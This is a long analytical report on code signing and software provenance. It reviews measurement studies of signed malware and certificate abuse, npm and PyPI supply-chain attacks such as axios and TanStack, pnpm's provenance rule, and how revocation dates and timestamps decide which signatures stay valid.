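Content Trust, PyPI's PGP signatures and `npm audit signatures` all left checking to individual users. Where anyone has measured such checks, few people made them, even among users of privacy software such as Whonix.

Cluster policies are the best counter-example. Kubernetes doesn't require signatures, so every organisation that enforces them has chosen to. Even if only one in ten does, that is far more than the share of Docker Hub downloads that used Content Trust. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the surveys count organisations rather than downloads and rely on people's reports about their own employers. But these differences in measurement alone are unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

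The main difference is how many people have to choose to check. One administrator can turn on a cluster policy that covers every deployment, including those by colleagues who have never heard of Cosign. Content Trust could work this way too, and Docker's notice implies that some organisations built cluster policies around it. But most people encountered it as a setting on their own computers that made many images unavailable and had no visible benefit.

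Checking signatures is also easier for an organisation than for a member of the public downloading a stranger's image from Docker Hub, because the organisation often signs the images it checks. It then knows which identity to expect and can fix a missing signature by rerunning its build.

Some organisations extend this to outside software. Six of the practitioners whom Kalu and colleagues interviewed said their teams reviewed third-party components and signed off on the ones they approved. One team brought components into its own systems and signed the internal copies directly. A cluster can then require the organisation's own signature, even if the original publisher signed nothing. That signature shows somebody in the organisation approved the copy, but the reviewer still has to establish where the original came from and whether it is safe.

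## Does vetting signers keep malware out?

A computer that checks every signature still depends on someone else to decide who should get a certificate. Microsoft expected publishers to hesitate before distributing anything harmful if they had to give their names. This deterrent works only if the names are real and the publishers keep control of their keys. Attackers have stolen keys from honest publishers and have passed identity checks under false names.

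### Keys stolen from honest publishers

Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and came to light in 2010, included Windows drivers signed with keys from two Taiwanese chip companies. According to *Certified Malware* (Kim, Kwon and Dumitras, 2017), the signatures helped the worm evade antivirus software and get past Windows' protections. One of the companies was Realtek, which had used the same certificate for its legitimate software. VeriSign had made no mistake in issuing the certificate, but Windows treated the attackers' driver as Realtek's.

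In early 2022, hackers broke into Nvidia and published two of its signing certificates with their private keys, which made this kind of forgery available to anyone. Both certificates had expired, but Windows still loaded drivers signed with them because of its exception for older certificates. Other criminals soon used the keys to sign hacking tools and remote-access malware in Nvidia's name.

An attacker may not need to steal a signing key. Induc, a virus first found in 2009, infected the computers of developers who used the Delphi programming language and inserted itself into the programs they compiled. Some of these developers then signed the infected programs and shipped them to customers. No identity check could have caught this, because the signers were who they said they were. Kim and colleagues found Induc on 93,016 machines, only 180 of which had the Delphi compiler.

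### Unwanted programs pass, malware sometimes does

*Certified PUP* (Kotzias, Matic and colleagues, 2015) was the first large measurement of how often signers abuse Authenticode. It covered about 357,000 suspicious Windows programs from 2006 to early 2015, most of them from VirusShare, a public malware collection. It separated malware, such as trojans and bots, from "potentially unwanted programs", such as adware and installers that add other software. Of the 142,513 signed files, 88% to 95% were unwanted programs, depending on how they were classified.

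Among the signed unwanted programs, 99.8% had a signature that was valid at some point, but only 37% of the signed malware did. Much of the other signed malware had a signature that didn't match the file, often because the attacker had copied it from another program. The study's figures imply that only about 9% of the malware had any signature at all, compared with about 84% of the unwanted programs.

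Kotzias and colleagues concluded that identity checks hindered malware somewhat but did not affect unwanted programs. The difference could also be due to how the two are installed. People usually install unwanted programs by running an installer, so publishers have a reason to pay for a verified name in the Windows dialog. Malware often installs itself silently through a security hole, which makes a signature less useful.

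The unwanted programs are a good test of Microsoft's prediction about names. Having to name a company didn't stop one distributor, OutBrowse, which used 40 companies in six countries to get 97 certificates from five authorities, at an estimated cost of $27,300.

### From stolen keys to purchased certificates

Kim and colleagues studied how malware authors got their certificates. They started with Symantec's records from 10.9 million computers and narrowed them to 153,853 signed files. They counted a file as malware only if at least 20 antivirus products flagged it, which left 325 samples. Of these, 189 had a proper signature, and 109 of those signatures still passed Windows' checks in 2017.

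The 189 samples used 111 certificates. If a certificate had signed both harmless programs and malware, the researchers inferred that an attacker had stolen the key or infected the developer's machine. They classified 72 certificates as stolen and linked three to Induc. Authorities had issued another 22 to impostors using the names of real people or companies, and five to shell companies. The researchers emailed 23 of the apparent victims of theft. The eight who replied all said they had used the certificate for their own harmless software, and five of them hadn't known about the abuse.

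The impostors often chose victims outside the software industry, such as a Korean delivery company. A business that has never needed a certificate is unlikely to notice that someone else has one in its name.

By 2017, criminals could buy certificates instead of stealing them. Kozák, Kwon and colleagues (2018), in *Issued for Abuse*, searched 28 internet forums and found four main sellers, who all said their certificates came straight from certificate authorities. One opened an online shop, and the researchers checked its stock every five minutes for 104 days. The shop sold 41 ordinary certificates for a total of $16,150 and also offered EV certificates, which require closer vetting, for $2,500 each. Sellers sent the EV certificates by post on USB tokens.

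The researchers also collected 14,221 validly signed malware samples from 2017, which used 1,163 certificates. Timestamps showed when attackers first used 603 of these certificates to sign malware. About 45% of the 603 were used this way within a month of being issued. A thief could steal a key at any point in a certificate's life, so thefts should be spread more evenly. The early peak suggests many buyers obtained certificates specifically to sign malware.

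Five of the certificates probably came from the online shop. All five were from Thawte, and their issue dates matched days when the shop added Thawte certificates to its stock. Kozák and colleagues put the probability of all five dates matching by chance at 0.0005%. The certificates also named British publishers, as the seller had advertised. These companies were new, and some had existed for only about a month.

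This evidence of a shift from theft to purchase is convincing, but the two studies can't show how large the shift was because their samples and methods differ. The method Kim's team had used to identify theft was also less reliable by 2017, because some criminals first signed harmless programs to build a good record with SmartScreen, Microsoft's reputation service.

### Three million signed files

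The largest study so far is *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, which Zhao, Zhang and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. They combined VirusShare files with a larger collection from a security company and kept the signed files that at least three antivirus products flagged as malicious. Of the 3,216,113 files left, 1,330,838 were malware and the rest were unwanted programs. The files were signed with 43,286 certificates.

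The researchers defined five types of abuse. Windows warns users about two of them: invalid signatures and certificates from untrusted issuers. The other three are more advanced because the attacker controls a certificate from a trusted public authority, and Windows can't distinguish the signed malware from legitimate software.

| Type of abuse | All files | Malware files | Certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
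| Invalid signature, often copied from another file | 1,287,115 | 1,092,762 | 20,672 |
| Certificate from an untrusted issuer | 15,035 | 9,872 | 8,259 |
| Stolen key | 21,991 | 7,010 | 284 |
| Certificate in a real person's or company's name, obtained by an impostor | 3,070 | 2,933 | 193 |
| Certificate in an invented name | 1,480 | 1,071 | 125 |
| Certificate from a public authority, type unknown | 1,887,730 | 217,469 | 22,650 |

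Some files and certificates appear in more than one row, because a file can have two signatures and an attacker can use a certificate in different ways.

The last row contains 97.4% of the certificates from public authorities. The researchers assigned types based on the reasons authorities gave for revoking certificates. "Key compromise" meant a stolen key. "Privilege withdrawn" meant that the abuser had got the certificate directly from the authority. In those cases, the researchers checked a company database to see whether the name was real. But authorities had revoked only 3,309 of the 23,252 certificates and given a specific reason for 598. Even after matching names and keys to classify more, the researchers classified only 602 in total. The study therefore doesn't show what share of attackers steal keys and what share deceive the authorities.

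Its headline figure for invalid signatures is also unclear, because the study reports that they "accounted for 89.5%" without specifying of what. The table gives 40.0% of all files and 82.1% of malware files. Among malware files with a known type, the share is 98.1%. None of these matches 89.5%, so 82.1% is the safer figure for malware.

According to Zhao and colleagues, four times as many files showed the advanced types of abuse in 2017–2023 as in 2010–2016. This is a count of files collected, not a rate, and the collection leans heavily towards recent years. Their comparison set of 15.2 million harmless signed files does too, with 88% dating from after 2017. Advanced abuse has continued, but the fourfold rise doesn't show that a growing share of signed software is malicious.

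The new data do support the contrast that Kotzias's team found. About 89% of the signed unwanted programs used certificates from public authorities, compared with 17% of the signed malware. But estimates for malware vary widely between studies:

| Study | Antivirus products that had to flag a file | Signed malware files | Share with a certificate from a trusted authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kotzias and colleagues, 2015 | More than 3 | About 7,000 | 37% |
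| Kim and colleagues, 2017 | At least 20 | 325 | 58% |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2026 | At least 3 | 1,330,838 | 17% |

In all three studies, at least a substantial minority of the signed malware came from people who had got past the identity checks or used the key of someone who had. The results don't show a trend, because each team collected and filtered its files differently.

### How impostors get through

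Zhao and colleagues found that certificates in invented names most often listed Russia, Armenia or Vietnam as the holder's country. Armenia ranked only 85th among countries listed on certificates for harmless software. Certificate authorities often rely on government records and company databases, whose quality varies by country. A lax company register in one country can therefore weaken protection for Windows users everywhere.

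Impostors also get several certificates out of one identity by slightly altering the company's name. They change "LLC" to its Russian equivalent, replace a capital I with a small l, or insert a character that looks like an ordinary space. Antivirus products first detected one group's malware in June 2021, and the authority Sectigo revoked the group's two earliest certificates. The group then got 16 more from Sectigo under false identities. Industry rules forbid authorities to issue new certificates to anyone they have found deliberately signing suspect code, but an authority can apply this rule only if it recognises the applicant.

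Some certificate authorities have a worse record than others. Sheridan (2019), in *Alphabet's Chronicle Explores Code-Signing Abuse in the Wild*, reported that 1,775 of 3,815 signed malware samples had certificates from a single Comodo issuer. Bigger authorities will have more abuse, but Zhao and colleagues adjusted for this by comparing each authority's share of malware with its share of harmless software. Sectigo, Comodo and WoSign still stood out. Windows trusts certificates from all approved authorities, so an attacker only needs to fool the most careless one.

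Attackers can also target the authority's own systems. Antipov (2026) reported in *75 украденных подписей DigiCert и троян 2008 года* that hackers got into a DigiCert system through a screenshot in a support request. The case involved 75 stolen signatures.

### Malware approved by the platform's owner

In Zhao's comparison, Microsoft's share of malware signatures was small relative to its share of harmless ones, and the researchers suggested that it might be very good at preventing abuse. But their malware collection ended in 2024, before a criminal group that Microsoft calls Fox Tempest began selling signatures from Microsoft's signing service in May 2025.

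Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) describes a service that let customers upload malware and get it back signed. The group behind it opened hundreds of accounts on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, and obtained more than 1,000 certificates, each valid for 72 hours. Applicants had to pass detailed identity checks, so Microsoft thinks the group very likely used stolen American and Canadian identities. One ransomware group used the service to sign fake Microsoft Teams installers, which it advertised to people searching for the real program.

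Microsoft took down the service in May 2026. It seized the group's website, shut down hundreds of virtual machines, and tightened its identity checks, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026). Criminals complained of trouble using the service, and the group tried to move its customers to another company's signing service.

The abuse continued after the takedown. That November, Rogue Authority's *A signed “photo” that installs Python* (2026) described malware disguised as a phone photo and signed with another three-day Microsoft certificate. (Rogue Authority is a malware blog whose analyses are the work of the AI model Claude.) Short-lived certificates limit the damage from a stolen key, but they don't help much against an impostor who can keep getting new ones.

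Microsoft has also signed malicious drivers. In June 2021, it confirmed that Netfilter, a malicious driver aimed at gamers in China, had passed through its approval programme. In December 2022, it suspended several developer accounts after security firms found attackers using Microsoft-signed drivers in break-ins, including to shut down security software. Because the drivers were signed, the attackers could access the core of the operating system.

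Apple had a similar failure in August 2020, about six months after its full notarization rules took effect. Researchers found that Apple had notarized a fake Flash Player installer containing Shlayer. Apple's automated scan had missed it, even though Shlayer was a common and well-known family of Mac adware. Apple withdrew its approval, but within days the attackers were distributing new notarized copies.

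These cases show that some malware gets past vetting by the platform's owner. They can't show whether owners do better than outside authorities, because neither Microsoft nor Apple has published how many malicious submissions it rejects.

### Keys kept in hardware

The industry responded to theft mainly by moving private keys from ordinary computers to USB tokens or hardware security modules, from which an intruder can't copy them. In December 2016, an association of certificate authorities published guidelines that required this, and Microsoft told authorities to comply from February 2017. When Kim and colleagues checked the policies of the ten largest authorities, only Certum followed the guidelines. Hardware storage became compulsory for all new publicly trusted code-signing certificates in June 2023.

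Zhao and colleagues count this as a notable improvement, but they don't compare thefts before and after the rule. Of the 602 certificates they could classify, 284 involved stolen keys and 318 involved false identities. In Kim's study of malware from 2003 to 2014, theft was about three times as common as identity fraud. The drop in theft's share is what one would expect if hardware had made keys harder to steal. But purchased certificates were already common in 2017, when few authorities followed the hardware guidelines, so something else must have started the shift.

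Hardware also doesn't protect against every kind of theft. An intruder who controls a publisher's computer may be able to sign malware while the token is plugged in. Nor does a token stop an impostor, because the authority issues them one like any other customer. Rogue Authority's *Five layers deep* (November 2026) analysed malware signed with a new EV certificate in the name of a Norwegian chiropractic practice. Somebody had obtained this software publisher's certificate despite the stricter identity check.

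### What the checks do achieve

Identity checks make signing more expensive for criminals. In 2015, an ordinary one-year certificate cost $172 from Comodo and $299 from Thawte. In 2017, the online shop that Kozák's team watched was charging $350 and $500. Fox Tempest's customers paid between $5,000 and $9,000, while Microsoft sells signing to honest developers for about $10 a month. Criminals were paying partly for convenience, but they would hardly pay so much if they could easily pass the checks themselves.

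Attackers also wouldn't pay for certificates if signatures didn't help them. Sellers advertised their certificates as a way past SmartScreen, and one charged $800 instead of $400 for a certificate that already had a good reputation. Signatures can also help malware evade antivirus products. Kim and colleagues copied old signatures onto five known ransomware programs. The signatures were invalid, but 34 antivirus products that had detected the originals each missed at least one of the copies.

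Attackers reuse certificates because getting them takes money and effort. This reuse helps investigators link files to the same attacker, and unsigned malware offers fewer such clues. Kotzias and colleagues grouped signed files by features such as shared certificates, keys, company names and addresses. The ten largest groups, all distributors of unwanted programs, accounted for 75% of the signed files. In a test on malware that other researchers had labelled, the method rarely put unrelated files together, though it often split one family into several groups.

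Defenders can also block certificates that have signed malware. In Zhao's data, such certificates from public authorities had each signed about 19 malware files on average, so blocking one can stop many files, including some that antivirus companies haven't seen. Authorities revoke fewer than one in five of these certificates, but defenders can block them without waiting for revocation. Kotzias's team published a list of more than 2,000 abused certificates that users could block in Windows themselves. Rogue Authority's *A signed PDF viewer that quietly takes orders* (2026) describes a newer public database, CertGraveyard, and says the blog's team has reported more than 2,500 signed malware samples.

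Revoking a certificate may only delay an attacker who can afford another. Rogue Authority's *A font with no letters* (2026) describes a fake document reader that attackers had signed with a certificate in one person's name. After SSL.com, the certificate authority, revoked it, they signed the same program with another SSL.com certificate in a different name.

### The attackers nobody counts

None of these studies can show how many attackers the checks deterred, because they all start from known malware. Suppose 100 criminals apply for certificates, the authorities reject 90, and researchers later find malware from the ten who succeeded. The researchers would find the same malware if only those ten had applied and the checks had rejected nobody. Criminals who are rejected may give up, steal a key or release their malware unsigned, and a collection of signed malware can't show how many did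 each.

The collections also miss malware that antivirus products haven't recognised. If a valid signature helps malware stay hidden, the studies will underestimate how much malware is validly signed. In Zhao's data, malware signed with stolen keys went undetected for an average of 66 days, compared with 25 for malware signed by impostors using real names, so the best-disguised files may be the most likely to be missing from the collections.

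Certificate authorities have some of the information needed to measure deterrence, because industry rules require each one to keep an internal database of rejected applications. Published totals would show how often authorities reject applicants, but not how many of those applicants were criminals or how many later got a certificate from another authority.

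## Can provenance expose a hijacked release?

Attackers who stole Windows signing keys could make malware look like the key owner's software. Provenance lets users check more than a name, but whether it can expose a hijacked release depends on what the attacker controls.

An attacker with a maintainer's stolen account or upload token can publish from any computer without running the project's build workflow, so the malicious release may lack the provenance that earlier releases had. If the attacker compromises the workflow, the malicious release comes with valid provenance that lists the correct repository and workflow.

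### A stolen account: axios

About 174,000 npm packages depend on axios, a JavaScript library for making web requests. In March 2026, attackers spent two weeks deceiving its lead maintainer. According to the maintainer's account in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026), they posed as the founder of a real company, invited the maintainer to a convincing Slack workspace, and arranged a video meeting. During the meeting, a message said that something on the maintainer's computer was out of date. The maintainer installed the supposed update, which was malware that gave the attackers control of the computer and access to the npm account.

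On 31 March the attackers published axios 1.14.1, then 0.30.4 for users of the older 0.x versions. Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026) shows how the hijack was visible in npm's public records. The project's build workflow had released the genuine version 1.14.0 through trusted publishing. Version 1.14.1 came directly from the maintainer's account, which now had a different email address.

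Anyone could read those records, but npm's installer did not act on them. According to VentureBeat, nothing blocked a release that lacked provenance even if the project's earlier releases had it, and the first infections came after 89 seconds. npm removed the malicious versions about three hours later.

### Refusing releases with weaker evidence

The installer pnpm has offered a check of this kind since November 2025, but users have to turn it on. It ranks releases from a trusted publisher highest, then those with provenance, then those with neither. If a stable version ranks below any stable version published before it, pnpm blocks the installation.

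In *A Difference Without a Distinction*, Igor Santos-Grueiro measured how often this rule blocks installs. In September 2026, he tried to install the latest versions of the 1,000 most-downloaded npm packages and of 997 others picked at random from recently updated packages. With the rule on, pnpm 10 failed to install 16 of the popular packages (1.6%) and 76 of the others (7.6%). In most cases, the package pnpm rejected was a dependency of the requested one.

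Most of the failures came from backports, which are fixes that a project releases for an older line of versions after moving on to a newer one. One backport, version 6.3.1 of semver, accounted for 14 of the 16 popular failures. semver is a library for comparing version numbers and has about a billion downloads a week.

In June 2023, semver's developers fixed a security hole in version 7.5.2 and published it with provenance. In July, a maintainer made the same fix for people still on version 6 and published it by hand as 6.3.1, without provenance. pnpm's rule orders releases by publication date, so it compares 6.3.1 with the earlier 7.5.2 and reports a "possible package takeover". Because 6.3.1 is still the latest 6.x release, the rule blocks installs of any package that needs the latest version 6. Of the 4,516 public GitHub projects that Santos-Grueiro found using the rule, 994 had made an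 exception for 6.3.1.

A pnpm user asked for the rule to compare versions only within the same line. One of pnpm's maintainers replied that a thief with a stolen token can publish on any line. The axios attack shows that both had a point:

| Release without provenance | Published by | pnpm's rule | The same rule within one line |
|---|---|---|---|
| semver 6.3.1 | A maintainer | Blocks it | Allows it |
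| axios 0.30.3 | The maintainers | Blocks it | Allows it |
| axios 0.30.4 | The attackers | Blocks it | Allows it |
| axios 1.14.1 | The attackers | Blocks it | Blocks it |

The records for axios 0.30.3 and 0.30.4 list the same account and contain no provenance, so a rule based on these records has to treat the two releases alike. The axios project had set up trusted publishing for its 1.x versions but still published 0.x versions with a long-lived token.

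Projects can avoid the false alarms by sending backports through their usual workflow. In April 2026, the developers of uuid, a library that generates identifiers, fixed a security hole in three older release lines on the same day. They published one fix by hand and two through their trusted publisher, and pnpm blocked only the manual release. Five days later they released that fix again through the trusted publisher, and pnpm accepted it.

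Users can also tell pnpm to skip the check for releases above a certain age. This removed all the failures among popular packages, because every release that caused one was more than 600 days old. The setting doesn't help with new backports, and pnpm will also skip the check for any malicious release that stays on the registry past the age limit.

### How many attacks the rule can catch

The rule can only catch an attack if an earlier release had stronger evidence. In npm's malware advisories from April 2023 to September 2026, Santos-Grueiro identified 1,654 existing packages that attackers had compromised. Only 289 of them, or 17.5%, had provenance or a trusted publisher before the attack. Two campaigns accounted for about half of the 289, and without those campaigns the share would be 9.3%. The share should rise as more projects adopt trusted publishing, but so should the number of backports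 the rule can block.

He also reconstructed 12 attacks that used stolen credentials, ten on npm and two on PyPI, with 41 malicious releases in total. The rule, or an equivalent for PyPI's attestations, flagged 17 of the releases, all from the five attacks on packages with earlier evidence. The registries had deleted the releases, so he relied on published reports and, for two of the five attacks, inferred that the provenance was missing.

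The attackers could have got 15 of those 17 releases past the rule. Thirteen followed releases that had provenance but no trusted publisher. pnpm checks whether provenance exists but not whether it comes from the usual repository, so the attackers could have built the malicious package in their own repository and attached genuine provenance from there. The other two were the axios releases, where the attackers controlled the maintainer's npm account and could have registered a trusted publisher of their choice.

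For the remaining two Ultralytics releases on PyPI, the attacker had an upload token. Because PyPI checked who signed an attestation, the attacker could not add a convincing one with the token alone.

### Comparing the signer's identity

A stricter tool could raise an alarm at any change of signer. Santos-Grueiro tried this on 165 packages with at least two releases signed through Sigstore. Comparing the full identity in the certificate raised an alarm for 125 of them, or 75.8%.

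The main reason was harmless. The certificate names the Git branch or tag from which the workflow ran, and many projects create a new tag for every version, so their identity appears to change with each release. When he ignored branches and tags, only 13.9% of the packages raised an alarm. PyPI also leaves branches and tags out of its own record of a package's publisher.

Even the strictest comparison would have missed all 41 malicious releases, because none had a Sigstore signature and the test skipped releases without one. A useful check has to treat a missing signature as suspicious and compare the signer when there is one.

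Checking the name of the publishing account doesn't help either, because the attacker uses the maintainer's account. Checking the account's email address as well would have exposed both malicious axios releases. But it also raised 17 other alarms across the packages in the study, and an attacker who knows about the check can leave the address unchanged.

Santos-Grueiro suggests that projects tell the registry which workflows may publish their packages, so that tools don't have to guess from past releases. In a replay of the attacks, a version of this policy stopped the same 17 releases as pnpm's rule. It also refused 31 of the 34 releases that had caused the failed installations, so projects would have to publish their backports through the declared workflow.

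npm and crates.io already offer part of this by letting a project refuse uploads made with tokens. If every project in the 12 attacks had been able to use this setting and had turned it on, it would have stopped the 20 malicious releases published with a stolen token alone, but none of the 21 that came from a stolen account. Someone who controls the account can also change its settings, so he recommends that registries delay such changes and record them publicly.

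### Waiting a day

Users can avoid many malicious releases without examining provenance. The 41 releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, so an installer that refused every release less than a day old would have blocked 36 of them. A seven-day wait would have blocked 40.

The five releases that a one-day wait missed came from two packages, eslint-config-prettier and @rspack/core. pnpm's rule flagged all five, so the two checks together would have stopped every release in the collection. But the rule added only those five to the releases the wait stopped, and attackers could have got past it by adding provenance of their own.

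Since version 11, pnpm has applied a one-day wait to new releases by default, but it installs a newer release if nothing old enough meets the request. The wait is strict only if users set the period themselves. A wait counted from a version's release date would also miss a malicious file that an attacker adds to an old version. PyPI introduced its 14-day limit on adding files to close this gap, according to a July 2026 announcement quoted by Willison (2026). PyPI knew of no attacker who had used the gap.

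The removal times come only from attacks that somebody noticed, so they say little about a patient attacker whose malware stays hidden for months.

### A hijacked workflow: TanStack

Attackers can also publish through a project's own workflow. In npm's malware advisories, Santos-Grueiro counted 119 malicious versions of 46 packages that came through the projects' own trusted publishers, and pnpm's rule flagged none of them.

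TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries for building web applications, suffered the best-documented attack of this kind. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in about six minutes, according to OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026). They did this without stealing a maintainer's password or changing the release workflow.

The attackers proposed a change to TanStack's code, and a badly configured workflow ran it with too many privileges. This let them leave altered files in a cache that the release workflow also used. When the release workflow next ran, it loaded the files and ran the attackers' code, which took the workflow's identity token and used it to publish to npm.

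The malware stole passwords and keys from people who installed the packages and used those credentials to infect other projects. It spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. One victim was Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) says that the attackers got into the company's GitHub environment but did not reach customers' production systems.

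The malicious TanStack packages had valid attestations that accurately listed TanStack's repository, release workflow and main branch. A user who required all three to match would still have accepted the malware.

### Which build level TanStack had

*TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* (Kurmi, 2026) reported that the packages had "valid SLSA Build Level 3 provenance attestations". Kurmi works for StepSecurity, which discovered the attack. Other reports used the same label. The SLSA project sets standards for secure builds, and Level 3 is its highest build level, so the label suggested that the strongest available protection had failed.

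SLSA replied that the attestations were valid but that npm's built-in provenance meets only Level 2. The levels, as SLSA's *Build* defines them, differ in how well they protect the build itself:

| Level | What it requires | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A record of how somebody built the package, which may be unsigned | Honest mistakes |
| 2 | A hosted build service that creates and signs the record | Tampering after the build |
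| 3 | A build service that also isolates builds from one another and keeps signing secrets away from the code it runs | Tampering during the build |

SLSA has a reason to defend its own standard, but the standard's definitions support its position. Level 3 prohibits a build from putting false entries in a cache that another build uses, which would have kept the attackers' files out of TanStack's release. It also requires that the workflow's code be unable to reach the secrets that sign the provenance. This would have stopped the attackers from taking the signing identity, although code already running inside a build could still have altered the packages.

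Level 3 would not have corrected the configuration mistake that let the attackers in. On GitHub, projects currently reach Level 3 by using a shared workflow that they don't write, so their users also have to trust whoever controls that workflow.

There were other signs of trouble with the TanStack releases. Both workflow runs that published malware ended in failure, yet new packages appeared while they were running. SLSA says that ordinary verification tools don't check whether a run succeeded, but that an alert on releases from failed runs could have exposed the attack within minutes. The packages had also changed. One that Kurmi cites grew from 190 KB to 905 KB, mostly because of a large file that didn't belong in it. Anyone who independently rebuilt that package from TanStack's source would have got a different result.

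An outside researcher spotted the attack within 20 to 26 minutes, according to Rescana's *TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack*, and npm removed the files later that evening. A strict one-day wait would therefore have protected users even though the provenance looked perfect.

### Malicious commits at Red Hat

Three weeks later, attackers compromised npm packages from Red Hat. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) says the company's initial investigation pointed to a compromised GitHub account, which somebody had used to add unauthorised commits to its repositories. Red Hat removed the affected versions from npm and said customers did not need to do anything.

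The security firm Wiz found that the account belonged to an employee and that the commits had bypassed code review, according to Help Net Security's *Red Hat npm packages compromised in new Mini Shai-Hulud malware wave*. Rescana's *Critical Supply Chain Attack Compromises 32 Red Hat @redhat-cloud-services NPM Packages* counted 96 malicious versions and reported that they were released through trusted publishing. Red Hat's bulletin confirms the stolen account and the commits, but the claim about trusted publishing comes from Rescana's report.

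If Rescana is right, better isolation would not have been enough. A Level 3 build service can build a malicious package from malicious source code and accurately record where the code came from. SLSA has separate standards for source code, under which a repository can record whether anybody reviewed a commit. Users could then refuse packages built from unreviewed code. This might have caught the Red Hat commits, but only if users' tools had required that record.

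### What investigators learned from Ultralytics

Provenance was more useful to investigators of an attack on Ultralytics, an AI library with almost 60 million downloads. In December 2024, attackers published four malicious versions on PyPI in two rounds. Schneier's *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack* reports that the first version contained code that downloaded a cryptocurrency miner.

PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) reports that the first two versions had attestations, which showed investigators that the releases had come through the project's GitHub workflow and not from a stolen upload token. The malicious code therefore had to be in the source repository or added during the build. Investigators later traced it to the build cache, which attackers would also use against TanStack.

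The second pair had no attestations, and no activity in the source repository explained them. The attackers had used an old PyPI token that the workflow could still access, possibly left over from before the project adopted trusted publishing. Ultralytics suffered both kinds of attack within days, and the attestations helped investigators tell them apart.

PyPI says this considerably narrowed the investigation, and Martin-Jones, in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*, also credits attestations with helping the people who responded. PyPI and Martin-Jones's employer, Google, both support the technology, and neither estimates how much time it saved. But the reasoning is easy to follow, and outsiders could check it. A registry's own records show how each file was uploaded, but independent researchers need public evidence.

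Provenance is evidence of how a file reached the registry. The Ultralytics investigators already knew the files were malicious, so provenance helped them find the cause. Someone installing a package has to decide whether it is malicious, and provenance is only a clue to that. The clue is strongest if the project has publicly committed to releasing everything through one workflow, because a release from anywhere else then clearly breaks the project's own rule.

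## Can a bad signature be withdrawn?

The registry can delete a release once investigators know it is malicious. But copies elsewhere still carry a mathematically valid signature, so someone has to tell users' software to reject it. On Windows, the authority that issued the publisher's certificate does this by revoking the certificate. How well revocation works depends largely on dates, because they determine which of the publisher's earlier signatures Windows still trusts.

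### Why code needs timestamps

People run programs for years after the publisher's certificate expires. If signatures expired too, publishers would have to sign and distribute all their old software again. A third party's timestamp prevents this by showing when the publisher signed the file.

Microsoft's *Security Advisory 2749655 and timestamping* (2012) sets out three of the checks that Windows makes:

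1. The certificate leads back to a root certificate that Windows trusts.
2. The authority has not revoked it.
3. The certificate is still valid, or a timestamp shows that the publisher signed the file while it was.

Between June and August 2012, Microsoft signed some files, including security updates, with faulty timestamps. The files worked, but their signatures would have become invalid when the signing keys expired, in some cases within months. Microsoft signed and released the files again, and it changed Windows to accept the faulty timestamps in the meantime. Few publishers can change the software that checks their signatures. When the certificates for Docker's official images expired, downloads failed for users who checked signatures.

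Timestamps also help attackers, because a timestamped signature on malware stays valid after the certificate expires. Authorities therefore have to keep publishing revocations for code-signing certificates indefinitely. They can stop listing a revoked website certificate once it expires, because it is then of little use to a thief.

### A stolen key on a timeline

When an authority revokes a certificate, it sets the date the revocation takes effect, which can be much earlier than the announcement. Windows rejects signatures timestamped after that effective date and accepts those timestamped before it.

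Suppose a thief copies a small publisher's key in 2025:

- **10 January:** An authority issues the certificate, valid for three years.
- **1 March:** The publisher signs version 1.0 of its program.
- **1 June:** The thief copies the key.
- **10 June:** The thief signs a first piece of malware, A.
- **1 July:** The publisher, unaware of the theft, signs version 1.1.
- **15 July:** The thief signs a second piece of malware, B.
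- **1 September:** Somebody notices the theft.
- **8 September:** The authority announces the revocation.

All four files have timestamps. The authority's choice of date decides which of them Windows will still accept:

| File | Revoked from 10 January (issue) | Revoked from 1 June (theft) | Revoked from 1 September (discovery) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | Rejected | Valid | Valid |
| Malware A | Rejected | Rejected | Valid |
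| Version 1.1 | Rejected | Rejected | Valid |
| Malware B | Rejected | Rejected | Valid |

The September date leaves both pieces of malware valid. The January date invalidates them, but also invalidates both of the publisher's own releases. The date of the theft is the best choice, but it still invalidates version 1.1. No date can keep that version valid and invalidate malware A, because the thief signed malware A before the publisher signed version 1.1. The publisher has to sign version 1.1 again with a new key and get it to users.

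Zhao and colleagues found that 77.78% of stolen certificates were still used to sign harmless files after the theft. The certificate authority may also not know when the theft happened and have to base the revocation date on the earliest malware found. If investigators have found only malware B, a revocation date of 15 July leaves the earlier signature on malware A valid.

The choice is easier if someone got the certificate under a false name, because there are no legitimate files to protect. The authority can revoke it from the day of issue, and in Zhao's data authorities did so for about 96.5% of the revoked certificates of this kind.

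### Late revocations and wrong dates

Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2018), in *The Broken Shield*, traced the revocation process from the discovery of malware to the user's machine. A certificate authority's revocation list gives the date from which a revocation applies, but not the day the authority published it. The researchers therefore checked 215 lists every day from April to September 2017 and recorded 2,617 newly listed certificates. They matched 254 of them to files on VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products.

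Certificate authorities took an average of 171.4 days to revoke a certificate after antivirus products first detected malware signed with it. The median was 38 days, and the range was 1 to 1,553 days. Industry rules gave an authority 24 hours to start investigating a report and seven days to revoke, unless the certificate's owner gave a good reason for delay. The study measured delays from the first detection, not from the first report to the authority, so it doesn't show how often authorities broke these rules. Its delay figures also leave out certificates that authorities never revoked, so they understate the problem in one way.

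Authorities can't revoke a certificate if nobody has noticed the abuse. To estimate how many abused certificates were in use, Kim and colleagues borrowed a method that biologists use to count wild animals:

estimated total = (number in sample 1 × number in sample 2) ÷ number in both

If one source contains 100 abused certificates, another contains 50, and 20 appear in both, the estimated total is 100 × 50 ÷ 20 = 250. The researchers applied this method to data from VirusTotal and the security company Symantec. On average, their estimate was 2.74 times the number of different abused certificates in the two sources, which means that nearly two in three appeared in neither. The true share is probably higher, because security companies exchange samples, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

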